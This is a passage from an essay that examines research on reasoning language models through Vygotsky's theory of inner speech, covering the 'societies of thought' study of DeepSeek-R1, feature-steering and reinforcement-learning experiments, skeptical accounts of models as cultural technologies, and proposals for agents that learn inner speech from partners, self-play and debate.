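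This gap is serious because the instructions list words such as "but", "wait" and "actually", along with any move from calculating to checking, as possible signs of a new perspective. By that standard, one person checking their own arithmetic could count as two or more perspectives. The personality scores may have the same source. One item in the questionnaire is "tends to find fault with others", so a passage that checks earlier work will look disagreeable, and a hesitant passage will look neurotic. The finding that DeepSeek-R1's voices have varied personalities may mostly reflect the fact that it checks its work and expresses doubt, which wouldn't require a society of distinct voices.

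### Strengthening a conversational feature

These comparisons can't show whether the conversational text helps the model or only accompanies better reasoning. To find out, Kim and colleagues intervened inside DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B, a much smaller model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's output. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into a long list of features. Only a few features are active at any moment, and researchers can often tell what kind of text activates each one.

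This autoencoder had 32,768 features. For each, a language model read about 50 passages that activated it and judged whether they came from conversations. Among the features that responded mostly to conversation and near the start of sentences, the researchers chose number 30939. It responds to words like "Oh!", and 65.7% of its passages were conversational. While the model worked on 1,024 Countdown puzzles, they added this feature to its internal state at every token:

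$$h'_t = h_t + s \cdot d_{30939}$$

Here $h_t$ is the state at token $t$, $d_{30939}$ is the feature's direction, and $s$ sets the strength. Accuracy rose from 27.1% to 54.8% with $s = 10$ and fell to 23.8% with $s = -10$. All four conversational behaviors increased with $s = 10$ and decreased with $s = -10$, even after adjustment for length.

This is a large effect for a single change to the model. To check that it didn't come from steering itself, the researchers strengthened 300 random features that leaned toward conversation and 300 that didn't, with 16 puzzles for each. The conversational features did significantly better, by about 4 percentage points. But feature 30939 gained almost 28 points, so most of its benefit must come from something particular to that feature rather than from a conversational manner in general.

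The traces printed in the paper suggest what this might be. In one puzzle, the model must make 75 from 46, 54, 52 and 77. Without steering, it writes a short paragraph in the tone of a textbook, uses numbers it wasn't given, and gets the puzzle wrong. With steering, it begins "Okay, so I have this problem" and, after a long search through combinations, finds (46 + 54) + (52 − 77). The feature may have switched the model into the long, exploratory style it learned from DeepSeek-R1. If so, the gain might come from the extra attempts. The researchers adjusted their counts of behaviors for length, but not the two accuracy figures.

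In a section on alternative views, Musat and colleagues fairly describe a rival account in which inner speech helps because it gives a model more computation before it answers, and the conversational form adds nothing. A test of this account would have to compare steered traces with equally long traces that search just as widely in an impersonal style.

Other research gives a further reason for caution. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) argues that a feature can respond to a cue word, and make the model write that word more often when strengthened, without containing anything about the reasoning itself. This applies here only by analogy, because the paper concerns features picked for separating reasoning from other text, while Kim and colleagues picked theirs for its link to conversation. If feature 30939 mainly makes the model write "wait" and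 "oh", those words may then lead it to try again, as they do in much of its training text. *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns* (2025) studies the same distilled model at the same depth. It identifies features that make "wait" more or less likely, then steers them to see how the reasoning changes. This method does not require treating "wait" as a social word.

The steered traces also activated about 316 more features that a language model had labeled as related to personality, and about 391 more that it had labeled as related to expertise. The researchers take this as a sign of more diverse perspectives inside the model. But the labels are very broad, and nearly half of all the features were labeled as expertise. Most of the expertise features with the largest increases concern numbers and equations, as one would expect from a longer attempt at an arithmetic puzzle. Two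 features appear on both lists with different descriptions. Feature 26139, for example, is described as social interaction and community engagement on the personality list and as the properties of integers on the expertise list.

### Dialogue without a teacher

In the experiment closest to a developmental study, Kim and colleagues followed Qwen-2.5-3B through its training on Countdown. Nine tenths of the reward depended on the right answer and one tenth on the right format. Every ten steps, they tested the model on puzzles outside its training set, and Gemini counted the four behaviors. Question-and-answer sequences increased first, followed by shifts and conflicts of perspective, which rose together. Shifts began to decline at around step 160, when the model could reach answers with fewer of them. Reconciliation hardly increased.

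This experiment avoids a weakness in the evidence from DeepSeek-R1, whose makers had fine-tuned it on examples in a conversational style. Qwen-2.5-3B was not fine-tuned on such examples, so any changes in its traces came from the reward acting on what the model had learned in pretraining.

Two of its traces illustrate the change. At step 40, the model had to make 29 from 53, 12, 64 and 28. It listed ten expressions, most of them containing numbers that weren't in the puzzle, and settled on 53 − 12 − 3, which is 38. By step 120 it was checking its attempts. Asked to make 14 from 3, 56, 66 and 44, it tried eight combinations and wrote between them that it had to rethink its approach or had no luck. Gemini assigned the calculations to one persona and the remarks to another. The researchers also stress that the personas call themselves "we", as if they recognized that they were a group, but mathematics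 textbooks use "we" in the same way, usually without referring to a group.

Gemini's scores for the opening of that second trace show a bigger problem. The passage contains four attempts, each followed by a statement that the result is not 14. Gemini counted four question-and-answer sequences, four shifts of perspective and four conflicts of perspectives. In a separate count of social roles, it found no requests or disagreements. It also counted four instances of verification, which the researchers classify as a cognitive strategy that conversation is supposed to encourage.

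The same four lines of arithmetic therefore raised three of the conversational counts and one of the cognitive counts. If this is typical, much of the growth in "conversational behavior" during training comes from the model learning to try something, check it and try again. That is a real improvement that nobody taught it directly. But the statistical link between conversation and checking would then exist partly because the same checking was counted as both.

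The trace also shows the limits of this society. Its second persona concludes that the puzzle might be impossible, and the first never challenges that, although 44 − (66 − 56) × 3 = 14 solves it.

### Dialogue against monologue

The last experiment compares dialogue with ordinary step-by-step reasoning. A larger model, Qwen-2.5-32B-IT, wrote 600 dialogues in which two to four characters with different personalities solved a problem together, and 600 step-by-step solutions to the same problems. Every example reached the correct answer. The researchers fine-tuned small models on 500 examples of one kind or the other, a step they call priming, and then trained them on Countdown by reinforcement learning.

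The models primed with dialogue learned faster. After 40 steps, Qwen-2.5-3B solved about 38% of the puzzles if it had seen dialogues and 28% if it had seen monologues. The gap was wider in Llama-3.2-3B, a model of the same size, which solved 11% with dialogues and 5% with monologues at step 70, and 40% and 18% at step 150. Since both groups had seen the same problems and answers, Kim and colleagues conclude that "conversational structure itself" produced the improvement.

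However, the two sets of examples differed in their instructions as well as in the number of speakers. For the dialogues, the characters were told not to be too polite and that disagreement can help. For the monologues, the only instruction was to reason step by step. The effect is visible in one of the printed pairs, a problem about two numbers whose greatest common divisor is 8 and whose least common multiple is 112. In the dialogue, the first character wrongly rules out one pair of factors, the second objects, and the first admits the mistake. The monologue covers both pairs and goes straight to the answer, 72.

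The dialogues therefore included examples of people making mistakes and correcting them, which were probably much rarer in the monologues. That difference could easily account for the faster start on a task like Countdown, where most first attempts fail. Fine-tuning a model on monologues in which one speaker makes and corrects the same mistakes would separate the explanations. Musat and colleagues propose a similar comparison to test their theory, between agents trained on solitary reasoning and agents trained on disputes among several. Without the same control, a better result for the second group could again mean only that disputes contain more corrections.

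It is also unclear what the small models practiced on. The methods section describes the examples as Countdown puzzles, but the three printed pairs use the problem about divisors, one about assigning outfits to fashion models, and one about people swapping colored balls. In the last, three characters take turns describing the swaps and never disagree.

The paper gives two accounts of the models' final accuracy. The main text reports that the dialogue-primed models reached a higher final accuracy, while the caption to the learning curves describes both groups as eventually converging. Another caption adds that the unprimed Qwen model also caught up, by adopting conversational behaviors. Dialogue examples seem to help a model learn faster at first, but it is doubtful that they raise its final accuracy.

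To test whether the benefit carries over to other subjects, the researchers primed models with Countdown dialogues and then trained them to judge political claims, using a set of 23,299 from the fact-checking site PolitiFact. These models improved faster early on than models without priming, but no group was primed with monologues, so the comparison doesn't show that the dialogue was responsible. The researchers acknowledge that all of these experiments used small models on simple tasks.

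### Which human stages the results could match

Fernyhough's expanded inner speech is the closest human counterpart to what Kim and colleagues describe. Reasoning traces also go back and forth in full sentences, and do so more when a problem is hard. The resemblance holds even if most of the "conflicts" are self-corrections, since people's inner speech is full of those too. But it would then be weaker than the researchers claim, because the traces would resemble inner speech in how the thinking proceeds without containing other people's points of view.

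Private speech is a less exact match. Like a child's talk to herself, a trace consists of full words that serve the writer's own task, and the steering experiment gives some reason to think the words help. But children talk to themselves less often and more quietly as they become skilled at a task. In Qwen-2.5-3B, the behaviors that Gemini counted increased along with skill for most of training, and only shifts of perspective began to decline before the end. The experiments don't address condensed inner speech.

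The training had no counterpart to external dialogue, because Qwen-2.5-3B received only a number after each attempt. The model also developed in a different order from Vygotsky's child, who begins in conversation. It began with flat lists of expressions and wrote something like a conversation 80 steps later.

A defender could answer that the social stage took place in pretraining, when the base model learned how people argue from the arguments in its training text, and that the reward only brought this out. This is reasonable, but the study doesn't test it, because every model in it was pretrained on ordinary human text. One could test it by pretraining a small model on text without interviews, plays, forum threads and other exchanges, giving it the same reward, and seeing whether its traces still came to contain questions and objections. If they did, what looks like internalized conversation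 would be something any learner picks up from having to check its own work.

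## The view that models take only the written products of reasoning

The people who wrote a model's pretraining text learned to reason by talking with parents, teachers and friends. The model has only what they wrote down afterwards. So a skeptic can say that, even if the text is full of arguments, the model receives the results of a development it never went through.

Vygotsky criticized a similar idea about children. In his chapter on school learning, he accuses Piaget of supposing that mature thought exists ready-made in the adults around a child, who adopts it once her childish thinking stops getting in the way. He compares this to a snake shedding one skin to grow another. Vygotsky thought new ways of thinking had to grow out of the ones the child already had. The skeptic claims that the view Vygotsky rejected for children is roughly right for language models, except that a model has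 no earlier way of thinking to replace.

### Speech for an absent reader

People in conversation usually both know the topic, and they can see each other's faces and hear each other's tone. A reader is somewhere else and probably has something else in mind, so a writer needs more words, more exact words and complete grammar. Vygotsky called writing the most elaborate form of speech. He held that people never leave out the subject in writing, sometimes leave it out in conversation, and always leave it out in inner speech. A language model therefore learns from the form of language that he considered least like inner speech.

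Suppose a woman who spent two years looking after her father is applying for a job. As she plans her letter, she may say only "the gap" to herself. On Vygotsky's account, those two words could stand for the dates, her worry about how they look, and the memory of an application that failed. She decides not to apologize for the gap, tries a sentence, deletes it, and writes, "From 2022 to 2024 I cared for my father full time." If her letter ends up in a model's training text, the model is trained on that sentence but not on "the gap", her decision or the deleted attempt.

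Vygotsky thought the changes a writer makes between a first draft and a final copy reflect her thinking. Even a writer who doesn't draft on paper usually says to herself what she is going to write, and he regarded this mental draft as inner speech. Most of what people publish is the final copy.

Gaskin draws the same contrast for language models in *Egocentric Speech in Children and Machines*, a set of slides from 2024, noting that models learn from written language, which differs from both spoken language and abbreviated inner speech. Adults wrote most of it, so it probably contains little babbling and few of the self-evident remarks common in early childhood. Gaskin also cites a 1990 estimate by Korba that inner speech, expanded into its written equivalent, runs at about 4,000 words a minute. At that rate, one minute of the woman's thought about the letter would fill a dozen pages, while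 the sentence she wrote has eleven words. The estimate is uncertain because it relies on people spelling out what a fragment of inner speech contained, and they may add to the thought as they do so.

Recording the woman's inner speech wouldn't solve this problem, because the transcript would read "the gap", and Vygotsky thought such fragments were hardly intelligible to anyone but the thinker. Developers can, however, train models on reasoning that somebody has written out at length. Gwern's *'inner monologue (AI)' directory* lists a 2025 article in which Maini tries to measure the rise of such data in OpenAI's models since 2023. Maini points to models that weren't designed to write reasoning traces but have started "thinking out loud". If Maini is right, the missing monologue is less of a problem for recent models than for older ones. But written-out reasoning is still composed as written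 text, and some of it may come from other models, as some of DeepSeek's pretraining text did.

### Words before deeds

In Vygotsky's account, a child can already solve simple practical problems by the time she begins to speak, as Luria observed. She also has needs, including the need to communicate, which Vygotsky writes develops throughout infancy and which her first meaningful word depends on. And she has a particular adult who watches what she does and responds to it. Once she can speak, she can give herself the guidance this adult first gave her about things she was already trying to do.

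Vygotsky ends his book with a line from Goethe's Faust, who rewrites the opening of St. John's Gospel as "In the beginning was the deed." Vygotsky agrees, and adds that the word comes at the end of development and crowns the deed.

A language model has no tasks of its own before it is trained on text. Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, describes the start of pretraining in his talk *State of GPT* (2023) as downloading a large amount of public data and turning all the text into one very long list of integers. Nobody responds to what the model does with these integers, whereas a child who says the wrong word may not get the milk she wants.

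Vygotsky also thought that writing builds on speech. A child learning to write must do without the sound of words and without a conversation partner. He called written speech "the algebra of speech" because it depends on spoken language as algebra depends on arithmetic. He used this to explain why schoolchildren's writing lags six to eight years behind their speech, even though they use the same vocabulary and grammar in both. A language model starts with written language instead.

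Karpathy drew a similar contrast in an October 2025 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about AI, quotes him as saying that developers are building "ghosts or spirits" rather than animals. Evolution produced animals' brains, whereas models are trained by imitating people and the data they have put on the internet.

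The missing needs also affect how well a learner can understand other people's words. Vygotsky held that a desire, interest or emotion lies behind every thought, and that nobody fully understands a remark without knowing that motive. Someone who says that a clock stopped because it fell may mean that it wasn't his fault. The theater director Stanislavsky wrote down such motives for his actors. When a character in one play tells a visitor how glad she is that he has come, Stanislavsky notes that she is trying to hide her confusion. A language model learns from people's words without such notes about their motives.

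But Stanislavsky worked out the motives from the script, and a model may learn to do something similar. Gaskin, drawing on work by Andreas (2022), suggests that a language model represents the person behind the words to the extent that this helps it predict them. It could therefore learn what an embarrassed host is likely to say next without ever having been embarrassed, though it would still have no motive of its own for saying it.

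The argument from order shows that models learn in a different order from children, but it leaves open whether they can reach the same result. Vygotsky criticized psychologists who assumed that learning to write must repeat the stages of learning to speak. A skeptic therefore has to say what the child's order contributes to the result. The best candidate is the connection between words and action. The girl with the shoelaces was already pulling at them when her father gave her the rhyme. A base model has been trained on many descriptions of people guiding themselves with words, but it has not used words to guide anything.

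### Text completion as primitive thinking

In *LLMs and the ZPD*, Peter Wallis makes a more specific proposal about what models lack. One of his examples is GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, a language model that plays fairly good chess with the right prompt. Given the opening of a game as a list of moves, such as "e4 e5", the model continues the list. Wallis argues that each token stands for a move and that nothing in the list shows that the knight on one square is the same knight later on another. On his view, the model completes the performance of a good game without representing a board or pieces.

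He compares this to a simulated robot vacuum cleaner in a maze. The robot has a few built-in behaviors, such as going west, sleeping and eating, and remembers the order in which they occurred. To choose its next move, it looks for a remembered sequence that resembles recent events and prefers one that ended in eating. The robot has no map and no goal, though an observer might think it was planning a route to its food. Wallis believes that animals and infants choose their actions this way, which he calls Type 1 thinking. Type 2 thinking uses symbols that stand for things, so a thought can be true or false.

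A child gets from Type 1 to Type 2 with the help of adults. Wallis imagines a small girl, Amara, who wakes up and says "duck", or something like it. Her grandfather thinks this means she wants to see the ducks, so he takes her to the pond. She learns that the sound leads to ducks, and only later that it refers to them. Her progress depends on her grandfather always treating her noises as if they meant something.

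Wallis thinks language models are still at the stage before this help. In his view, they produce words for their effect in a social practice, such as convincing people. In 2024 Google's AI search advised people to put glue on pizza. Wallis thinks the model had learned from text how people convince each other, but making a good pizza is a different practice that involves handling food. He therefore prefers to say that models dream rather than hallucinate.

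The term "primitive thinking" comes from Vygotsky's circle, who applied it to children, apes and people without schooling. In one of their studies, a researcher showed a peasant a hammer, a saw, a log and a hatchet and asked which of them could share a name. The peasant said that the log belonged with the others. When the researcher pointed out that the others were tools, he replied that tools are no use without wood. The researchers concluded that he reasoned about the work to be done rather than about categories. But his reply was also a good argument, which is a reason to be suspicious of the label "primitive".

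A chatbot given the same four objects would almost certainly group the three tools and call them tools. Schooled people give this answer, and the model would give it because they wrote most of its training text. By the circle's own test, then, the model resembles the researcher more than the peasant. Wallis could reply that the model is only performing the practice of classifying things. But then no answer in words could show that a model had got beyond primitive thinking, and he would need evidence about what happens inside it.

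The chess example has the same weakness. A list of moves doesn't record where each piece is, but a model that kept track of the board would predict the next move better, so training might well teach it to keep track. Wallis quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, making the general argument that a model has to understand what people are saying to be really good at predicting the next word. Wallis gives an alternative to Hinton's explanation, but no test that would favor one over the other. His simulation involves a robot, not a language model, and he doesn't discuss models trained with reinforcement learning on checkable answers. He also doesn't explain how anyone would teach a model to think with symbols.

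### A technology for passing on what people have thought

Wallis still treats a language model as a kind of thinker, which could perhaps be taught. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) argue that this is the wrong category. They compare models with writing, print, libraries and markets.

Shalizi (2025), who co-wrote the article, explains that an idea can pass from one mind to another only in some outward form, such as speech, a diagram or a demonstration. A cultural technology changes how ideas pass between minds, as printing and sound recording did. Shalizi thinks language models do the same, and describes them more as a new form of information retrieval than as minds.

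Markets are social technologies because they condense what many people know. A price sums up many facts about what something costs to make and how much people want it, so buyers can use it without knowing those facts. Farrell and colleagues argue that a large model condenses human writing in a similar way. The model loses much of it, but people can rearrange what is left, for instance by turning ornate prose into plain language. Farrell and colleagues also think chatbots seem like people because humans have long used invented characters to pass on information, and they call chatbots successors to characters such as Hercules and Peter Rabbit.

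One of their examples is a person who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter. In their view, this person is dealing, through a machine, with thousands of earlier applicants and the workers who rated the model's answers. The woman who had looked after her father could ask for the same help. The sentence she got back would draw on the ways many other people had explained a gap in their careers, but the program, like a book of sample letters, would never have worried about such a gap.

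If this is right, it makes little sense to ask whether a model has internalized anything, because internalization needs a learner. Farrell and colleagues point out that people perceive and act on a changing world, revise their beliefs about it and form new goals, and that cultural technologies would be useless without people who can do this. They accept that an artificial system might one day have these abilities too, but in March 2025 they thought existing systems were very far from having them and that making language models larger would not produce them.

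Models have since come to do more things that look like acting and revising. In his October 2025 post, Willison observed that coding agents were already very good at running tools in a loop. Such an agent edits a file, runs a test, reads the error message and tries again. Farrell and Shalizi nevertheless repeated in *AI as Social Technology* (May 2026) that treating large models as early forms of a "self-motivated" agent is a category error. They could defend this by stressing "self-motivated", since a coding agent works on a task that someone else gave it. That would preserve their claim about goals, but it would leave a smaller difference between people and models than the 2025 article described.

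James Evans, a sociologist who co-wrote the 2025 article, also co-wrote *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, the main evidence for the opposite view. The two works don't directly contradict each other. The 2025 article suggests building "society-like" ecologies, in which several large models with different perspectives debate one another, and Kim and colleagues claim to have found something similar inside the reasoning traces of a single model. Both groups expect combining perspectives to help solve hard problems. A technology that passes on human writing could also pass on the form of a debate as easily as it passes on a recipe.

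The two works are harder to reconcile on where the debate comes from. Farrell and colleagues trace what models do to things that people supply, such as text, ratings and skillful prompts. They add that even the newest reasoning models regularly start from a dialogue with a user. In the Countdown experiment, though, the reward came from a program that checked arithmetic, and the model still came to question its own attempts more often. If the reward only brought out habits already in the pretraining text, the model was still passing on what people had made. But if it created a habit that wasn't in the text, some of the model's reasoning didn't come from people, and Evans would have to qualify the earlier article.

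### What a written argument can carry

The best reply to the skeptic starts from Vygotsky's claim that writing, though it is speech without a partner, is also a conversation with a sheet of white paper and an imagined reader. He insisted that it is still "a conversational situation." The woman mentions her father to answer a question about the dates that she expects the reader to ask. In Fernyhough's terms, the letter is dialogic even though it has only one speaker. An essayist who raises an objection and then answers it puts both sides of the exchange on the page.

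Writing can even preserve reasoning that speech would lose. Vygotsky retells a story by Dostoevsky about six drunken workmen who hold a conversation using only one unprintable noun. The first says it with contempt, the second to doubt him, and a third in a rage at the first. The second then says it again to tell the third to keep out of it. A transcript would show the same word six times. Dostoevsky's readers weren't there, so he had to explain who was objecting to whom and why. This completeness makes writing very different from inner speech, but it also means a model trained on the story could learn how the argument went. A model trained on the transcript would learn almost nothing about it.

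Some experimental evidence supports this reply. Gaskin believes that step-by-step answers draw on patterns of reasoning latent in language, and he cites an experiment by Wang and colleagues (2023) on prompts that contain worked examples. When the reasoning in the examples was invalid, models still reached about 90% of the performance they had with valid reasoning, as long as the steps were relevant and in a sensible order. Wang and colleagues concluded that the models had already gained much of their reasoning ability in pretraining and used the examples mainly as a format. Copying only the look of reasoning, which a skeptic might infer from this result, would not explain why the models still solved the problems.

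Children also use the forms of reasoning before they have mastered them. Piaget asked seven-year-olds to finish the sentence "The man fell from the bicycle because", and some answered that he had broken his arm. Yet they used "because" correctly when they weren't thinking about it. Vygotsky thought this early use mattered, since children have to learn the grammar before the logic for the two to come together later. A model that has only the form of an argument may therefore have a basis for learning to reason, if later training does for it what talk and schooling do for the child.

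This reply abandons Vygotsky's claim about social origins, at least for the model. The woman can imagine a reader's question because real people have asked her questions. The model learns from the result of her experience without having had a similar one, so she did the internalizing, not the model. If models have something like condensed inner speech, the reply also leaves its source unexplained, since they didn't learn it from text that spells everything out.

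The written record is also selective, because writers mostly include the objections they can answer. If the woman had decided that the gap ruled her out, she would not have written the letter, and her reasoning would have left no trace. The text a model learns from therefore contains many more arguments that writers kept than arguments they abandoned. DeepSeek's researchers made a similar complaint about the example answers that people write for fine-tuning.

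Finally, the objections in a text address its writer's claims, so a model learning from the text gets no reply to its own mistakes. Such replies matter for human learners. In Kuhn and Crowell's three-year study, pupils who practiced writing essays ended up writing weaker arguments than pupils who had argued with opponents. A language model has read far more arguments than any of those pupils, but it is unclear whether this makes up for never having had to answer an opponent.

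## The view that internalization has to be built into artificial agents

Some researchers agree with the skeptics that a language model does not go through internalization by itself. But they think an artificial agent could, if engineers gave it a world to act in, partners who respond to what it does, and a way to turn the partners' words into guidance of its own. The partners would supply the replies that a model's pretraining text lacks.

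### Inner speech for a larger system

In a 2025 preprint, Buckner proposes starting with a language model and building the rest of the agent around it. He argues that a pure language model can't be an agent because its training text comes from a whole society of writers, with too many different perspectives for the model to have a single one of its own. He calls such models "agent smoothies". A pure language model also lacks memories that carry over between conversations, senses that give it one point of view, lasting aims, and anything to hold it to a plan.

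Buckner gives the example of a chatbot that answers an insult with an angry emoji and a retort. If the user deletes the insult and replaces the angry emoji with a happy one, the model will continue as though it had enjoyed a joke. A person would still be angry if someone edited their letter in this way. Buckner says his description fits GPT-3 but perhaps not later systems. Companies now use hidden instructions and longer prompts to make their chatbots more consistent, but he thinks these mostly work around the problem without solving it.

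He would therefore combine a language model with separate components for perception, memory, imagination and control, and let it do for them what inner speech does for a person. He takes his list of these functions from the philosopher Andy Clark, who described six uses of language in 1998. A woman cooking dinner for twelve could use language in all six ways. She repeats the oven temperature so that she won't forget it. She reads the labels on two jars instead of comparing the white powders inside. She and her brother agree that he will make dessert, so neither has to decide again who will make it. She follows a recipe for a sauce she would probably never have discovered by trial and error, because some ideas are hard to reach without learning others first. She tells herself to watch the sugar. She writes down the cooking times, notices that two dishes need the oven at once, and changes the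 schedule.

Buckner thinks language models suit this job because their training text contains a culture's words for what is worth noticing. They also produce one token at a time, so their output can serve as a slow, shared channel that the faster components all read from. One of his examples is the Inner Monologue robot of 2022, whose language model plans using reports it receives as the task proceeds. In one simulated task, each block began in the bowl of its own color, and a person asked for the blocks to be put in mismatching bowls. The model wrote a goal for every block, such as putting the yellow one in the blue bowl, and then a first step. When the researchers made a block too heavy to lift and added a hint saying so, the model proposed finding a lighter one.

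The robot's words did several of the jobs on Clark's list, but the researchers used an existing language model, so the robot's inner speech came ready-made from pretraining, as in ReAct. Unlike the girl with the shoelaces, the robot could not learn to manage with fewer words through practice. Together, these are the main difficulty with Buckner's proposal as an account of internalization.

Voyager, another of his examples, comes somewhat closer. It uses GPT-4 to play Minecraft by writing small programs for actions such as mining coal, then keeps the programs that work and combines them into longer plans. GPT-4's parameters never change, but the system acquires skills it can use without working them out in words again.

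Buckner also leaves open whether the other components could use the words. For the rest of the mind to use inner speech, it would have to be both an imagined sound and a message that carries its own interpretation, and the philosopher Peter Langland-Hassan doubts that it can be both. Buckner has some hope because neural networks are good at translating between text and images. But he accepts that a language model's output might count as reasoning only if further components checked it and determined what to do with it.

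### Learning to say what a partner would say

Colas and colleagues proposed in 2022 that an agent should get its inner speech from other people, as a child does. They work on autotelic agents, which choose their own goals and practice reaching them. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer sets the goal in advance, such as winning at chess. Existing autotelic agents invented goals by exploring their physical surroundings, an approach Colas and colleagues associate with Piaget. These goals tended to be concrete and close to what the agent had already experienced. Colas and colleagues wanted to add a social partner who talks to the agent about what it is doing.

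On this view, internalization means building a model of one's social partners, so that a learner can give itself the guidance they would have given. The learner needs two kinds of model. An extractive model uses language that comes from somebody else. For example, an agent that repeatedly receives the instruction "grasp the red object" learns to attend to color when it chooses an action. A productive model generates the kind of language the agent has been receiving, such as descriptions, plans, explanations or goals. An agent needs a productive model to carry on alone, because with only an extractive model it depends on someone to keep talking to it.

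Their best example is a system called IMAGINE. An agent moves things around a simulated room while a partner describes what it has done, with remarks such as "You grasped a blue object" and "You put a green object on the table." The agent takes these remarks as goals and practices them. Because the same words recur in different remarks, it learns what "blue" and "grasp" each mean, and can often follow a new combination such as "grasp a green object". So far it has only extracted information from the partner's remarks.

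The agent then starts to recombine the descriptions itself. It forms the goal "put a blue object on the table", which nobody has mentioned, and tries to reach it. This makes it explore more, and it gets better at following new instructions because it has practiced a wider range of goals. The new goals also reflect the partner's interests. If the partner only comments on objects and their colors, the agent will invent goals about those. Recombination can also mislead the agent, since feeding a cat is only partly like feeding a plant, but Colas and colleagues think such guesses are still a useful place to start.

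This is closer to Vygotsky's account than Buckner's proposal is, because the words come from outside, concern what the agent has just done, and later direct its actions when the partner is silent. But the partner only describes, and never asks why the agent wants the blue object on the table or protests that the table is full. An agent trained this way would acquire a source of instructions, whereas Fernyhough's theory requires a second point of view.

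According to Buckner, earlier versions of this system relied on a simulated person to make the remarks. In LMA3, a successor from 2023, Colas and others replaced that person with a language model, which described what the agent had done and proposed new goals. In a text-based kitchen, the agent learned to pick up a yellow potato or chop a carrot, and later pursued goals such as using all three types of potato in one dish. Using a language model saves much human effort, but it also means that the agent, like Buckner's robot, has fluent words available before it has talked to anyone.

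Colas and colleagues warned in 2022 about relying on language models in this way. The models contain a culture's errors along with its knowledge, and cultural knowledge can discourage a learner from looking further, as belief in an Earth-centered universe once held back astronomy. Children learn to question what adults tell them. Colas and colleagues think agents should likewise act in the world to test what a language model suggests, and be able to revise the model afterwards.

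### Practice partners and imagined thoughts

In *The SocialAI School*, Kovač, Portelas and colleagues (2023) began building the kind of environment this program needs. Their software generates small grid worlds in which an agent has to use another character to succeed, for instance by following its pointing gesture. They also tested how scaffolding affects an agent's learning, borrowing the psychologist Jerome Bruner's idea of a caretaker who gradually helps less and expects more.

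The other characters follow scripts, so researchers can control exactly how much help an agent receives. The scripts also prevent the agent from persuading or confusing the characters in ways the programmer didn't foresee. Kovač and colleagues describe the software as a first step and do not claim it is enough to produce a socially competent agent.

The robot system in *Inner Speech as Behavior Guides* (2026) has no partner. Its makers wanted robots to imitate the variety in how people do a task, which is difficult when a robot learns only which action follows each situation. They showed recordings of people doing the task, eight at a time, to a model that processes images and text, and asked it to write the thoughts that would distinguish each performance from the others. They turned these descriptions into lists of numbers and trained a second network to generate similar lists from the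 last few images the robot had seen. A third network chose the robot's movements from its current view and the latest list. The system updated the list at intervals, and a user could also set it at the start by describing the behavior she wanted.

Generated inner speech raised a robot arm's success rate at lining up a box from 66% to 80%, although its movements were slightly less varied. With settings chosen for variety, the robot succeeded 72% of the time and its movements were more varied than before. In Overcooked, a two-player cooking game, the system scored 152 points with a simulated human partner in one kitchen, compared with 116 without inner speech.

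To test whether the content of the inner speech mattered, the researchers replaced it with random numbers. The robot did worse than with the descriptions but still better than with no inner speech, so part of the improvement came from something other than what the descriptions said. Perhaps any extra signal helps the robot commit to one of several ways of moving. The descriptions probably account for the rest, but a model wrote them by watching strangers and inventing their thoughts, and the robot never took part in a conversation.

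The researchers say they took inspiration from Vygotsky without claiming to reproduce how people think. They take predicativity to mean that inner speech emphasizes actions and relations over objects, whereas for Vygotsky the part left out could just as well be the action.

### Playing against oneself

A stricter test of the third view would be to train a model through exchanges with another agent and then examine it alone, as the classroom experiments did with pupils. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) did this with games. One language model played both sides of tic-tac-toe, a simple form of poker and a negotiation game, writing out its reasoning before each move. Rewards came only at the end of each game, 1 for the winning side and −1 for the losing side.

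Some positions are easier to win from than others, and moving first is an advantage in tic-tac-toe. Liu and colleagues therefore compared each result with the usual result for that side:

$$A_{G,p} = R_p - b_{G,p}$$

Here $R_p$ is the reward for player $p$, and $b_{G,p}$ is a running average of the rewards for that player's role in game $G$. If the first player averages 0.3, a win counts for 0.7 and a loss for −1.3. The second player then averages −0.3, so a win counts for 1.3. Without this correction, training became unstable, and the model's reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost none.

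They then tested the model alone on eight sets of questions, mostly in mathematics and science. For comparison, they fine-tuned other copies on 25,000 games played by a stronger model. The average scores, in percent, were:

| Model | Before training | After copying expert games | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
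| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

Self-play beat imitation in every comparison, though the gains were small for the two models that had already had further training. A changing opponent also helped. When the model trained against a fixed opponent, Google's Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite, its win rate rose from 0% to 62.5%, but its reasoning improved less than it did with self-play. Liu and colleagues think the model had learned that opponent's weaknesses. In self-play, the model always faced an equal, and its win rate stayed at 51% or 52%.

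Self-play may not have led the model to internalize an opponent. Only the model's move, such as a square or a bet, entered the game, so the opponent could not question the reasoning behind it. Liu and colleagues used a language model as a judge, and it found that the model went through cases one by one in 72% of games late in training and in 71% of mathematics solutions. It found expected value calculations in 78% of games but in only 28% of solutions. A person can learn both without imagining anybody else's view. Liu and colleagues also cite a study in which a model that played visual games alone got better at mathematics, so a second player may not be necessary for this kind of transfer. Self-play also lacks the unequal partner in Vygotsky's account, an adult who can already do what the child can't.

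### Training a debate into one model

Debates between language models are closer to conversation. Several copies of a model each answer a question, read one another's reasoning, and revise their answers over a few rounds. *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (2023) found that this improved results and suggested using the debates to train the original model. It also reported that the copies usually came to agree, but sometimes on a wrong answer, which they then confidently affirmed.

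Luo, Jin and colleagues (2026) carried out this suggestion on a large scale in *AgentArk*. Five copies of a model debated each problem. The researchers kept the reasoning that reached the known correct answer, preferring cases in which a copy corrected its own mistake after criticism, and fine-tuned a smaller model on it. In a second method, they fine-tuned the smaller model on up to three different correct solutions that a stronger model had picked from each debate. In a third, they trained a separate network on the debates to score individual steps of reasoning, and used its scores as the reward for reinforcement learning of the smaller model.

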